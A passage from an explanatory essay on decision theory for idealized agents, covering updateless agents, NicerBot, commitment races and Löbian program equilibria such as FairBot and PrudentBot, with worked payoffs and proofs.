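which is highest when x is 1. The agent one-boxes and gets 10 points, where a policy of two-boxing gets 1. By step n it can calculate that the box is full and that taking both would bring 11, but its policy doesn't use that information. If the predictor instead fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the agent does best to one-box just over 95% of the time, for about 10.05 points.

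If f(n) is larger than g(n), the agent can work out the prediction by the time it chooses its policy. It then treats the amount in the opaque box as the same under every policy, so two-boxing looks one point better again. Making f(n) only slightly smaller than g(n) may also fail, because the predictor has to reproduce the comparison of policies as well as the beliefs behind it. No single f works against every predictor. For example, an agent with f(n) = log n still two-boxes against a predictor that runs for only log log n steps.

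Agents that rely on proofs instead of probabilities would find this hard to imitate, according to a comment beneath *Predictable Exploration*. An agent that searched only for short proofs would one-box, because it could see that the predictor would be able to prove that it one-boxed. But it would be limited to short proofs in every other problem too. To stop early only when that helps, the agent would need a stage early enough that the predictor could still prove what the agent would do, and late enough that the agent could check that the predictor makes no mistakes. According to the comment, there is probably no such stage, because of limits on what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. An inductor has an easier task, since it can come to trust a predictor without proving that the predictor is sound.

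### NicerBot

In the prisoner's dilemma, choosing early doesn't always restore the correlation. Suppose the only policies are to always cooperate and to always defect. Exact copies that explore together still cooperate. But if the twins explore independently and the early stage already knows which policy each of them normally chooses, the correlation gap between policies disappears, as it did between acts, and both choose to defect.

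Agent Simulates Predictor avoids this because the predictor reacts to the policy. A partner can react too, because each player's policy receives beliefs from step n, when the other player's choice at step f(n) is already predictable. *Predictable Exploration* proposes one such policy, NicerBot, which estimates the probability that its partner will cooperate and then cooperates with slightly higher probability.

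With the usual payoffs, a player that cooperates with probability x against a partner that cooperates with probability y expects 1 + 2y − x points. NicerBot sets y to x + ε, so its partner expects 1 + x + 2ε points and raises its own score by cooperating more. The table shows the results if NicerBot predicts its partner correctly and ε is 0.02.

| Partner cooperates with probability | NicerBot cooperates with probability | Partner's score | NicerBot's score |
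|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 1.54 | 1.48 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 2.02 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The small addition is meant for when two NicerBots meet. Each aims to cooperate with slightly higher probability than the other, so the only stable result is that both cooperate with certainty. Without it, two players that matched each other could settle on any shared probability of cooperating, including zero.

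The third row of the table shows why Demski says that a pair of NicerBots isn't an equilibrium. NicerBot can't cooperate with a probability above 1, so once its partner reaches 0.98, further cooperation only lowers the partner's payoff. The partner does best by stopping exactly ε short of full cooperation. Demski thinks play might plausibly hover near NicerBot, but he says he doesn't know which behaviours are possible.

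Some partners don't respond to the incentive. LIEDT and its causal counterpart LICDT both defect against NicerBot because, by the time they compare acts, they already know how likely NicerBot is to cooperate, and neither act changes that probability. They get 1.04 points when they could have had about 2.

A shrewder partner can cause a different problem by defecting against NicerBot on purpose to hold out for a more generous policy, which the post calls NicerBot++. Suppose the partner cooperates 70% of the time with a player that always cooperates, and defects against everyone else. If the player gives in and always cooperates, the partner gets 2.3 points and the player gets 1.4, which is still better than the 1 point from mutual defection. An agent that learns which policies score higher will therefore learn to give in. Once policies can respond to each other, the players have to settle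 how to divide the gains from cooperation as well as whether to cooperate.

### How early is early enough

The function f determines how updateless the agent is. In the mugging with a digit of π, the agent pays only if the digit is too hard to calculate in f(n) steps. A slower-growing f makes the agent pay in more cases, but the agent also chooses its policy using cruder beliefs for longer. If the inductor needs 40 steps to form good beliefs, an agent with f(n) = log₂ n needs about a trillion steps of thinking before it chooses sensible policies.

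Sometimes an agent has the information so early that no choice of f helps. Demski imagines someone who examines an agent's program and runs it only if it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it is still unsure whether it exists when it chooses its policy, it chooses to plant. But if its designers gave it axioms about itself, it knows from the start that it exists and sees no reason to plant them.

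Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick", since it gives no guidance about f and the results hold only in the limit. It also fails in a problem called Troll Bridge for every f that keeps growing. The early stage has to be late enough that the agent's beliefs have settled, but early enough that the agent hasn't yet learned what it should ignore, and nothing guarantees that any stage meets both requirements.

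Richard Ngo asked beneath Demski's post whether it would help to add another stage, in which the agent runs the inductor for f(f(n)) steps and uses those beliefs to decide how the stage at f(n) should choose the policy. For an agent with a million steps, the beliefs at step 4 would then determine how the policy is chosen at step 20. Martín Soto, who has worked on logical updatelessness with Demski, replied that every added stage gives more protection against knowing too much but bases the first decision on even less knowledge. Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for muggings at the beginning and deciding on them at once. This has the same problem, because an inductor that has barely started can't recognise a mugging.

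Soto concluded that the problem is "fundamentally unsolvable" in full generality. An agent's choices at an early stage are chaotic because it hasn't taken enough information into account, but it loses correlation if it takes in too much. It could perfectly separate the information it needs from the information that destroys correlation only if it had already thought about both or happened to start with the right prior.

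### Racing to choose first

The NicerBot++ example also shows that agents might want to choose early for a worse reason, to gain at the other player's expense by thinking less. Suppose one player chooses its policy at step 20 and the other at step 40. The second player may be able to work out the first one's policy before choosing its own. If the first has committed to cooperating 70% of the time with full cooperators and defecting against everyone else, the second gets 1.4 points if it cooperates fully and at most 1 otherwise.

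Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents that care only about consequences give in to commitments they learn about, so each has a reason to commit before it learns about the other's commitments. "Before" refers to the order in which the agents reason about each other, which may differ from chronological order. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. No real agent knows every mathematical truth, so each has to decide how long to think before becoming updateless. The agents would all benefit if they all thought longer, but each has an incentive to stop early.

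If both agents stop reasoning too early, they can commit to incompatible demands. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. That solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other system uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully, and they end up at war even though neither meant to be aggressive.

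Exact copies with the same f avoid this, because both choose the same policy and can see that two aggressive commitments would clash. Agents that merely resemble each other lack this protection, even if both are updateless.

### Soto's argument and the replies

Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that an agent has to decide, for every piece of information, whether to let its later acts depend on it. If it does, it can adapt to the facts, but others who foresee how it will adapt can exploit this. An agent that ignores the information keeps its bargaining power but can't correct its mistakes. Learning everything first and then deciding what to ignore doesn't avoid this tradeoff. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, others can exploit the dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent is being updateless.

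Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent learns freely. It responds to each fact as its past self would have wanted, so no information can hurt it. Soto agreed, and said he had described agents as "scared" of information only as an illustration. But the past self still has to decide, from its prior, which facts should affect which acts. Agents with different priors will decide differently, and updatelessness provides no way to settle the difference.

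This reply seems right to me as regards bargaining, though it leaves the twin game largely untouched.

 Twins with the same prior reach the same view of which facts to use, so they have no difference to settle.

One commenter proposed that agents use everything they calculate and be updateless only about what they observe. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, which would end commitment races. It would lose money in muggings that use digits of π, but the commenter expected those to be rare. Soto doubted that the line between calculation and observation is sharp, and saw no guarantee that other agents would respect it. The proposal also creates a problem for twins, because an agent learns by calculation what it and its twin will do, and that knowledge can destroy the correlation between them.

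Another commenter thought that careful design could make agents immune to bullying, and used Chicken as an example. Suppose that if one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 3 points and the second gets 1. If both swerve they get 2 each, and if they crash they get nothing. An agent first proposes a fair draw to decide who swerves, which gives each driver 2 points on average. If it finds that the other driver has already committed to going straight, it goes straight too with a probability slightly above one third. The bully then expects just under 2 points and would have done better to accept the draw. The agent also does worse than if it had swerved, expecting about 0.67 points instead of 1.

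This removes the incentive to commit first if the other driver foresees the response and accepts the same standard of fairness. Soto replied that the other driver might instead commit to punishing anyone whose standard differs too much from its own, which leads back to Kokotajlo's war.

Soto also argues that even very intelligent agents are not bound to find a solution. As a Go player gets stronger, it beats humans more easily but has no easier time beating a copy of itself. Bargaining may be more like playing against a copy, because smarter agents get better both at cooperating and at taking a larger share. He accepts that most thinking may be safe in practice and that agents with favourable priors could coordinate well, but he claims that no method works for every prior.

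### Letting the prior change

Some proposals compromise between using new information and ignoring it. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers agents that committed to a policy before they had thought of every relevant possibility. When such an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it revises its prior to include it and uses the revised prior to reconsider its policy. For example, an agent committed to paying Omega might think for the first time of No-mega, which rewards people for refusing to pay Omega. The agent would give No-mega some prior weight and work out again whether paying is worthwhile, but it would still ignore the fact that the coin has landed tails.

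Demski explores a larger change in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024), under which an agent eventually uses even ordinary evidence. Suppose Omega returns every week to ask for another $100 because of the same coin toss. A fully updateless agent pays forever. Demski considers an agent whose prior lags behind its evidence but eventually includes every fact. This agent stops paying for the old toss, but it can go on paying if Omega uses a new coin each time. Demski doesn't endorse this as a requirement of rationality. He uses it mainly to show how easily an updateless agent can fail to learn.

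His main worry is that an agent needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior includes strange worlds. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance to a world of lizards that reward anyone whose policy is to refuse muggings on Earth. If the reward is large enough, the agent refuses, even though it can see that it is on Earth. A commenter pointed out that ordinary agents can also start with absurd beliefs, such as a belief in a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples. Demski answered that evidence can weaken such a belief in an ordinary agent, while an updateless agent keeps giving the lizard world its original weight.

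Demski suggests that an agent facing repeated muggings should pay only some of the time, which would bring some of the benefit without sacrificing too much in any one possible world. In Demski's example, an agent has $500 and Omega asks for $100 up to five times on one coin toss. If the agent maximizes the product of its final wealth on the two sides of the coin, it pays twice, which leaves it with $20,500 on the winning side and $300 on the losing side. Paying all five times would leave it with nothing on the losing side. Soto objects that an agent facing five identical muggings can pay in some and refuse in others, but in each one it still either uses the information or doesn't.

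*Geometric UDT* (2025) turns this into a general rule. Demski divides the prior into hypotheses H and treats the choice of policy as a bargain among them. If they can't agree, the agent does what an ordinary agent that updates on its evidence would do. Otherwise it chooses the policy π that maximizes the product, over all the hypotheses, of

E(u | π, H) − E(u | fallback policy, H).

No hypothesis should end up worse off than under the fallback, so the lizards can't take over the agent's behaviour on Earth. But as one commenter noticed, two losses multiply to a positive number, so the agent must exclude policies that make any hypothesis worse off. The rule also fails if two hypotheses rank policies in exactly opposite orders. No policy then benefits both, so the product is never above zero, and the rule doesn't distinguish a useful bargain among the other hypotheses from no bargain.

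How the agent divides its prior into hypotheses also matters for twins. In the previous section, two agents' common origin inclined both toward cooperating or both toward defecting, and each followed that inclination 90% of the time. If each inclination is a separate hypothesis, the partner's probability of cooperating is 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other, whatever the agent's own policy. Defecting is then worth one point more under both hypotheses, so no bargain between the hypotheses leads to cooperation. The correlation came from the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis was true, and it disappears when the rule evaluates each hypothesis separately. Exact copies still cooperate, because their policies match under every hypothesis.

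## How Löb's theorem lets two programs cooperate

An updateless agent cooperates with its twin only if it ignores some of what it could deduce about itself and its twin. In Löbian cooperation, each agent instead reads its partner's program and cooperates if it can prove that the partner will cooperate.

### Games between programs

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an act. He drew on John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A program can therefore read its opponent's code before choosing an act. For example, two people who share a computer might each submit a program that decides whether to open its owner's private disk space to the other person.

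A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by switching programs while the other player's stays the same. Two copies of DefectBot, a program that always defects, form a program equilibrium because no program gets more than 1 point against DefectBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium carries over to the game between programs in this way.

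Programs that read each other also have equilibria that the original game lacks. Tennenholtz's main example is a program with this rule:

Cooperate if the opponent's text is identical to this program's own text. Otherwise, defect.

If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 2 points. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and that player gets at most 1 point, so neither has a reason to change. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each found this solution in the 1980s. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the program CliqueBot.

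Comparing texts can sustain many other outcomes. Tennenholtz describes a program that prescribes an act, possibly random, for each player and punishes any player whose program text differs. Such programs can sustain any combination of independent strategies that gives each player at least as much as it could get while the others punish it. In the twin game this minimum is 1 point. One player could therefore always cooperate while the other cooperates 70% of the time, in which case the first would get 1.4 points on average and the second 2.3.

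### One changed character

If one player adds a blank space to the end of a line in their copy of CliqueBot, the program runs the same way, but the two texts no longer match. Both programs then defect and get 1 point each instead of 2. Howard wrote his version in BASIC, while McAfee wrote his as a formula in the mathematical theory of computation, so these two would also defect against each other. A program could carry a list of acceptable texts, but then the programmers would have to anticipate each other's programs.

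Ideally, a program would respond to what its opponent does rather than to how the opponent's code is written. One way is to run the opponent's program and copy its act, but if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program ever acts. Simulation can work if each program occasionally cooperates without simulating.

One can prove what a program does without running it. For example, one can prove that a program that doubles whole numbers always outputs an even number, although no one could test it on every input.

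### What arithmetic can prove about proofs

The proofs here use Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard system of axioms for the whole numbers. A proof in PA is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A program can check whether a text is a valid proof, so it can search for a proof of a given statement by checking all possible texts, shortest first.

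PA is only about numbers, but a number can encode any text, including a program or a proof. PA can therefore express the claim that a program cooperates with a certain opponent, or that some number encodes a PA proof of x, as a claim about numbers. Logicians abbreviate the second claim as □x. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) distinguishes □x, a sentence that can appear inside a PA proof, from "PA proves x", which is an assertion about PA made from outside.

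Below, x → y means "if x, then y". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* entry gives three rules for the box, which the logician Martin Löb formulated:

- **Necessitation:** if PA proves x, then PA proves □x. Once a proof exists, PA can verify it.
- **Distribution:** PA proves □(x → y) → (□x → □y). A proof of "if x, then y" and a proof of x together make a proof of y.
- **Iteration:** PA proves □x → □□x. If x is provable, then it is provable that x is provable.

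None of these rules leads from □x to x. Mathematicians trust that whatever PA proves is true, but that doesn't mean PA can prove □x → x for every x.

### Löb's theorem and its proof

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability. Kurt Gödel had already shown that if a sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability, PA can't prove it. It was much less clear whether PA could prove Henkin's sentence. Löb found that it can, as a consequence of a more general theorem:

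If PA proves □x → x, then PA proves x.

The proof uses an auxiliary sentence L, which is equivalent to "if L is provable, then x". A technique of Gödel's for building self-referential sentences guarantees that such a sentence exists. Suppose that PA proves □x → x. The argument then runs as follows:

1. PA proves L → (□L → x), because of how L is built.
2. By necessitation, PA proves □(L → (□L → x)).
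3. By distribution, PA proves □L → □(□L → x).
4. Distribution also breaks up the right-hand side, so PA proves □L → (□□L → □x).
5. By iteration, PA proves □L → □□L.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give □L → □x.
7. The supposition was that PA proves □x → x, so PA also proves □L → x.
8. But □L → x is equivalent to L, so PA proves L.
9. By necessitation, PA proves □L.
10. From □L and □L → x, PA proves x.

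The supposition enters only at step 7. Everything before that holds for any x at all.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when x is a falsehood such as 0 = 1. The sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 then means that PA is consistent, and PA can prove it only if PA also proves 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

### Two FairBots

FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. The ideal version searches proofs of every length, so it needs unlimited computing power. A version that searches only proofs up to a fixed length also works if the limit is large enough.

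Take two FairBots, F and G, written by different people in different programming languages. Let A be the statement that F cooperates with G, and B the statement that G cooperates with F. PA can prove from the two programs' code that

A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A,

where ↔ means that each side is true exactly when the other is. The programs cooperate for this reason:

1. Suppose that "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable and B is provable.
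2. Since A is provable, G finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. Since B is provable, F finds the proof and cooperates, so A is true.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

A proof of each program's cooperation therefore exists, and both searches find one. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result in an unpublished draft. The argument uses only the two equivalences, not the fact that both programs are FairBots of the same design. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues stress in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that such programs can cooperate without any prior coordination beyond reading each other's code.

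### Why the argument isn't circular

Each FairBot goes through a fixed list of possible proofs, looking for a proof that the other program will cooperate. When two FairBots meet, whether the list contains such a proof doesn't depend on how far either search has got, so neither program is waiting for the other. This answers an argument, set out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), that two FairBots must defect because each is waiting for proof that the other will cooperate and neither has an instruction to take a "leap of faith" and move first.

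The argument assumes only the conditional claim in step 3, which PA can verify from the code. It would be circular if it assumed that the programs cooperate. For most statements, a claim of this form is no easier to prove than the statement itself. For example, PA can't prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" unless PA is inconsistent. FairBots are unusual because a proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate. When a FairBot plays an exact copy of itself, the statement that it cooperates is equivalent to the statement's own provability, so this statement is one of the sentences Henkin asked about.

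Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection by showing that a proof of cooperation exists. Without such a proof, both programs would defect, which is why mutual defection also looks consistent with the code at first. The result depends on what the programs search for. Duclaux and colleagues also study CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. The same argument, with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, shows that two CupodBots defect against each other. A designer whose program cooperated by default and searched only for proof of defection would therefore get the worse outcome.

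### Why no opponent can exploit FairBot

A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate. If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, the opponent does cooperate, so FairBot is unexploitable.

This makes a pair of FairBots a program equilibrium, because neither player can get more than their current 2 points by switching to another program. If the remaining FairBot cooperates, the new program must be cooperating too, so the player who switched still gets 2 points. If FairBot defects, that player gets at most 1.

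Consistency alone wouldn't protect FairBot. Suppose FairBot searches for proofs in PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. This system is consistent, because PA can't refute the axiom, but it isn't sound. Suppose also that the opponent cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and defects otherwise. The opponent will defect, but the unsound system proves that PA proves 0 = 1, and hence that the opponent cooperates. FairBot therefore cooperates and gets nothing.

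Barasz and colleagues show that even this FairBot cooperates with other FairBots, including one that searches in PA plus the true axiom that PA *is* consistent. The two systems contradict each other, but both include PA, which is enough for the Löbian argument. Cooperation therefore requires less agreement between proof systems than one might expect, though a FairBot's safety still depends heavily on the soundness of its own system.

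### The program that always cooperates

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, because PA easily proves that CooperateBot will cooperate. FairBot gets 2 points, although it could safely have defected and got 3.

Barasz and colleagues count cooperating with CooperateBot as a fault, and they argue that people who find this unfair are too quick to think of CooperateBot as a trusting person. In their deliberately silly example, someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. The patient is formally in a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, but nobody would infect their friends to repay it.

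The example shows that some constant cooperators don't deserve kindness. Others might, but the players in this puzzle care only about their own points, so they prefer 3 to 2. FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot can also undermine mutual cooperation. If both players use FairBot, one can switch to CooperateBot and still get 2 points. The other could then switch to DefectBot and get 3.

### PrudentBot

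Barasz and colleagues propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if its opponent passes two tests:

- **Cooperation test:** PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- **DefectBot test:** PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. The DefectBot test checks whether the opponent defects against a program that always defects. Like FairBot, PrudentBot can't be exploited, because it cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

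| Opponent | Passes cooperation test | Passes DefectBot test | PrudentBot's act | Points (PrudentBot, opponent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | No | Yes | Defect | 1, 1 |
| CooperateBot | Yes | No | Defect | 3, 0 |
| FairBot | Yes | Yes | Cooperate | 2, 2 |
| PrudentBot | Yes | Yes | Cooperate | 2, 2 |

DefectBot always defects, so no sound system can prove that it cooperates. CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test because it cooperates even with DefectBot.

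FairBot passes the DefectBot test because PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA proves that DefectBot defects against FairBot, so PA would be inconsistent if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 has the axiom that PA is consistent, so it proves that FairBot's search fails and that FairBot defects. PA proves that PA+1 proves this, so only the cooperation test remains. PA therefore proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot exactly when FairBot's cooperation is provable, and FairBot's own rule gives the same equivalence with the two programs swapped. These are the equivalences that held between F and G, so both programs cooperate.

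When PrudentBot plays itself, it passes the DefectBot test because PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot's search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails. PrudentBot then cooperates with itself exactly when PA proves that it does, and by Löb's theorem, PA does prove this.

A pair of PrudentBots is a program equilibrium, and so is PrudentBot paired with FairBot. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* notes that the second pair is also a strong Nash equilibrium, meaning the two players can't both gain by changing their programs together either. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has no strong Nash equilibrium, since two defecting players would both gain by switching to cooperation together.

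### Why the DefectBot test needs a stronger system

The DefectBot test requires a proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot, which means proving that PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so proving that PA can't prove some statement also proves that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can't prove its own consistency.

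If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, FairBot and PrudentBot itself would fail the DefectBot test. PrudentBot would then defect against both, and FairBot would defect in return. PA+1 is just strong enough to avoid this.

PrudentBot needs an even stronger system to cooperate with some opponents. One example is a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA. Proving that this search fails against DefectBot requires the assumption that PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1 can't prove. The standard PrudentBot therefore defects against this FairBot, although it would be a good partner. Barasz and colleagues point out that PrudentBot could keep its cooperation test in PA but run its DefectBot test in a much stronger system, PA+n, where each step up adds the axiom that the previous system is consistent. PrudentBot would then cooperate with more opponents without becoming exploitable.

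### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent acts toward it and toward certain simpler modal agents. CooperateBot and DefectBot are also modal agents, since their actions never vary. CliqueBot isn't, because its action depends on how its opponent's program is written.

Barasz and colleagues prove that the definitions of any two modal agents determine exactly how they play each other. Rules that refer to each other don't always do this. Two agents that each copied the other's act could both cooperate or both defect. If one agent instead tried to match the other's act while the other tried to mismatch, no pair of acts would satisfy both rules. Modal agents avoid both problems because their rules refer to the opponent's acts only inside a box, and theorems from the 1970s guarantee that such a system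 of rules has exactly one solution.

One can calculate the solution level by level, starting from 0. At each level, a statement counts as provable in PA if it is true at every lower level, and as provable in PA+1 if it is true at every lower level other than 0. Every statement counts as provable at level 0, because there are no lower levels. Level 0 represents the possibility, which PA can't rule out, that PA is inconsistent. Each higher level assumes that one more system in the series PA, PA+1, PA+2 is consistent. The action a program settles on is the one it actually takes.

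| Level | FairBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot against CooperateBot | PrudentBot against FairBot | PrudentBot against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 1 | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 2 | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| 3 and above | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |

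The table also shows which system is needed to prove each result. PA proves what is true at every level, so it proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself. FairBot's defection against DefectBot begins at level 1, so proving it requires PA+1. PrudentBot's defection against CooperateBot begins at level 2, so proving it requires PA+2.

Problems of this kind can be very hard to compute in the worst case. However, *A primer on provability logic* reports that two members of Barasz's group wrote a program that computes how modal agents play each other, and that it was fast enough to verify the examples in their work. According to Duclaux and colleagues, Berns also formalized the modal agents in 2026 in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks.

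Modal agents respond only to behaviour. If PA proves that two programs act alike against every opponent, a modal agent treats them alike, even if their source code differs. An extra blank space in the code, which would stop two CliqueBots from cooperating, therefore makes no difference to a modal agent.

Another theorem shows that PrudentBot needs something like its DefectBot test. Suppose a modal agent considers only how its opponent acts toward it, not toward third parties. If PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that the agent cooperates with CooperateBot. This is because FairBot's cooperation with the agent is then provable, as CooperateBot's always is, so the agent cannot tell the two apart.

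### Why no program is best

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot but worse against some other opponents. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with every other program, so no program can get the highest possible score against all opponents.

Restricting the opponents to modal agents doesn't solve this. If two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, another modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. TrollBot, for instance, cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot but defects against PrudentBot, because PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, a caution that protects it against other opponents.

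A second difficulty is that modal agents can't exploit some weaknesses. JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperated with FairBot's exact text and defected against everything else would therefore exploit JustBot. No modal agent can do this, because JustBot and FairBot act the same way and modal agents can't treat them differently.

Some opponents also show too late that they will cooperate. WaitFairBot, which has a version for each number K, cooperates if it finds a proof in PA+K that its opponent cooperates and a further condition holds. That condition is true but takes PA+(K+1) to prove. In the calculation by levels, WaitFairBot therefore defects at every level up to K, and its opponent at first treats it like DefectBot. If the opponent's action against DefectBot has settled to defection by level K, it defects against WaitFairBot at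 that level. WaitFairBot's search then fails at every higher level, and both programs defect. For this reason, any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough, and K = 1 is enough for PrudentBot.

These results rule out several simple definitions of a best program, but Barasz and colleagues leave open whether a more modest definition could work. They don't expect TrollBot or JustBot to arise naturally, but they do expect programs that ignore their opponents and programs that respond to predictions. PrudentBot handles typical examples of both kinds well. This is a reasonable case for PrudentBot, but it rests on a guess about which opponents exist. They also caution that their theorems show only that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical, because their agents exchange source code with perfect reliability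 and may need impossibly long computations.

### Cooperation without conditional expectations

An EDT agent relies on p and q, its partner's probabilities of cooperating given each of the agent's own acts. Self-knowledge can make these probabilities equal or leave them undefined. FairBot's rule depends only on whether PA proves that its partner cooperates, so it never has to condition on an act it won't take, and it doesn't need to explore. It also doesn't need to be ignorant of its own policy, because it never compares cooperating with defecting. When two FairBots meet, PA proves what both will do, and they still cooperate.

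The player compares the programs and chooses which one to submit. Because the opponent reads the submitted program, this choice causally influences what the opponent does. A CDT player who expects to face FairBot gets 2 points by submitting FairBot and 1 by submitting DefectBot. Against DefectBot, the player gets 1 point with either program. CDT can therefore recommend submitting FairBot even to a player who is nothing like the opponent.

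This justification applies only if the submitted program determines the act. If the partner were already certain to cooperate, a player who could still override its program would get 3 points by defecting. But a partner that reads the player's full decision procedure, including its willingness to override, would find no proof that the player will cooperate, and would defect.

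## Cooperation with a limit on proof length

The ideal FairBot searches proofs of every length, but a real program has to stop searching at some point and act. Against DefectBot, the ideal FairBot would search forever and never defect. Since no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) doesn't count FairBot as a program in the usual sense.

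The version with a limit is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DupocBot(k) looks for a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If k is 10, DupocBot defects even against CooperateBot, because the proof that CooperateBot cooperates is longer than ten symbols. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) considers a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages. That is ample for a proof of the equally simple fact that DefectBot defects.

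### Why the limit looks fatal

The limit on proof length creates a problem for two DupocBots that two ideal FairBots don't have. To prove that its partner cooperates, a DupocBot has to prove that the partner's search finds a proof of at most k symbols. The obvious way is to write out the partner's proof and verify it line by line, but this takes more symbols than the proof itself. The same is true of the partner, so it seems that each program needs a proof longer than the other's and that no limit would be enough for both.

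Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, who had around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% wrongly predicted that the search would run out and the program would defect, mostly because they pictured an endless nest of proofs about proofs. Working up from small limits doesn't help, because DupocBot(k) searches for a proof about a partner whose limit is also k.

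The prediction is wrong because the proof can be much shorter than k symbols. A single argument can cover all large values of k, and applying it to one value takes few symbols beyond those needed to write that value down.

### The bounded theorem

Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Write □ₖx for "x has a proof of at most k symbols", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. In its simplest form, the theorem is:

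If the system proves □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, then there is a threshold above which it proves p(k) for every k.

The proof system has to meet four conditions:

- It can describe any computable function.
- It can write the number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does. Traditional Peano Arithmetic writes 5 with five successor marks, so a program with a limit of a million couldn't even name its limit within a million symbols.
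- It allows abbreviations, so that a proof needs to spell out a long expression only once.
- Checking a proof has a bounded cost. If x has a proof of n symbols, the system can prove that fact in at most E(n) symbols, for some computable function E.

The general theorem replaces the limit k in the hypothesis with a computable function f(k). This function must eventually exceed every fixed multiple of E(c log k), for every constant c. If E(n) is proportional to n, f(k) only has to grow faster than log k, as f(k) = k does.

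### Where the proof stays below the limit

The argument needs an intermediate length g(k), much larger than log k but small enough that E(g(k)) is much smaller than k. If E is linear or polynomial, g(k) = (log k)² works. The argument also uses a self-referential sentence Ψ(k), defined as "if Ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".

1. The system proves once, for all k, that Ψ(k) is equivalent to what it asserts. Applying this to a particular k takes a number of symbols proportional to log k.
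2. Suppose Ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. Together with step 1, it gives a slightly longer proof of "if Ψ(k) has a proof that short, then p(k)".
3. Checking the supposed proof gives another proof, of at most E(g(k)) symbols, that Ψ(k) does have a proof that short.
4. Joining the proofs from steps 2 and 3 gives a proof of p(k). Its length is about g(k) + E(g(k)), plus a multiple of log k, which is less than k once k is large.
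5. By the theorem's hypothesis, p(k) is then true. So the system has shown that if Ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k). This is just what Ψ(k) asserts, so the system has proved Ψ(k).
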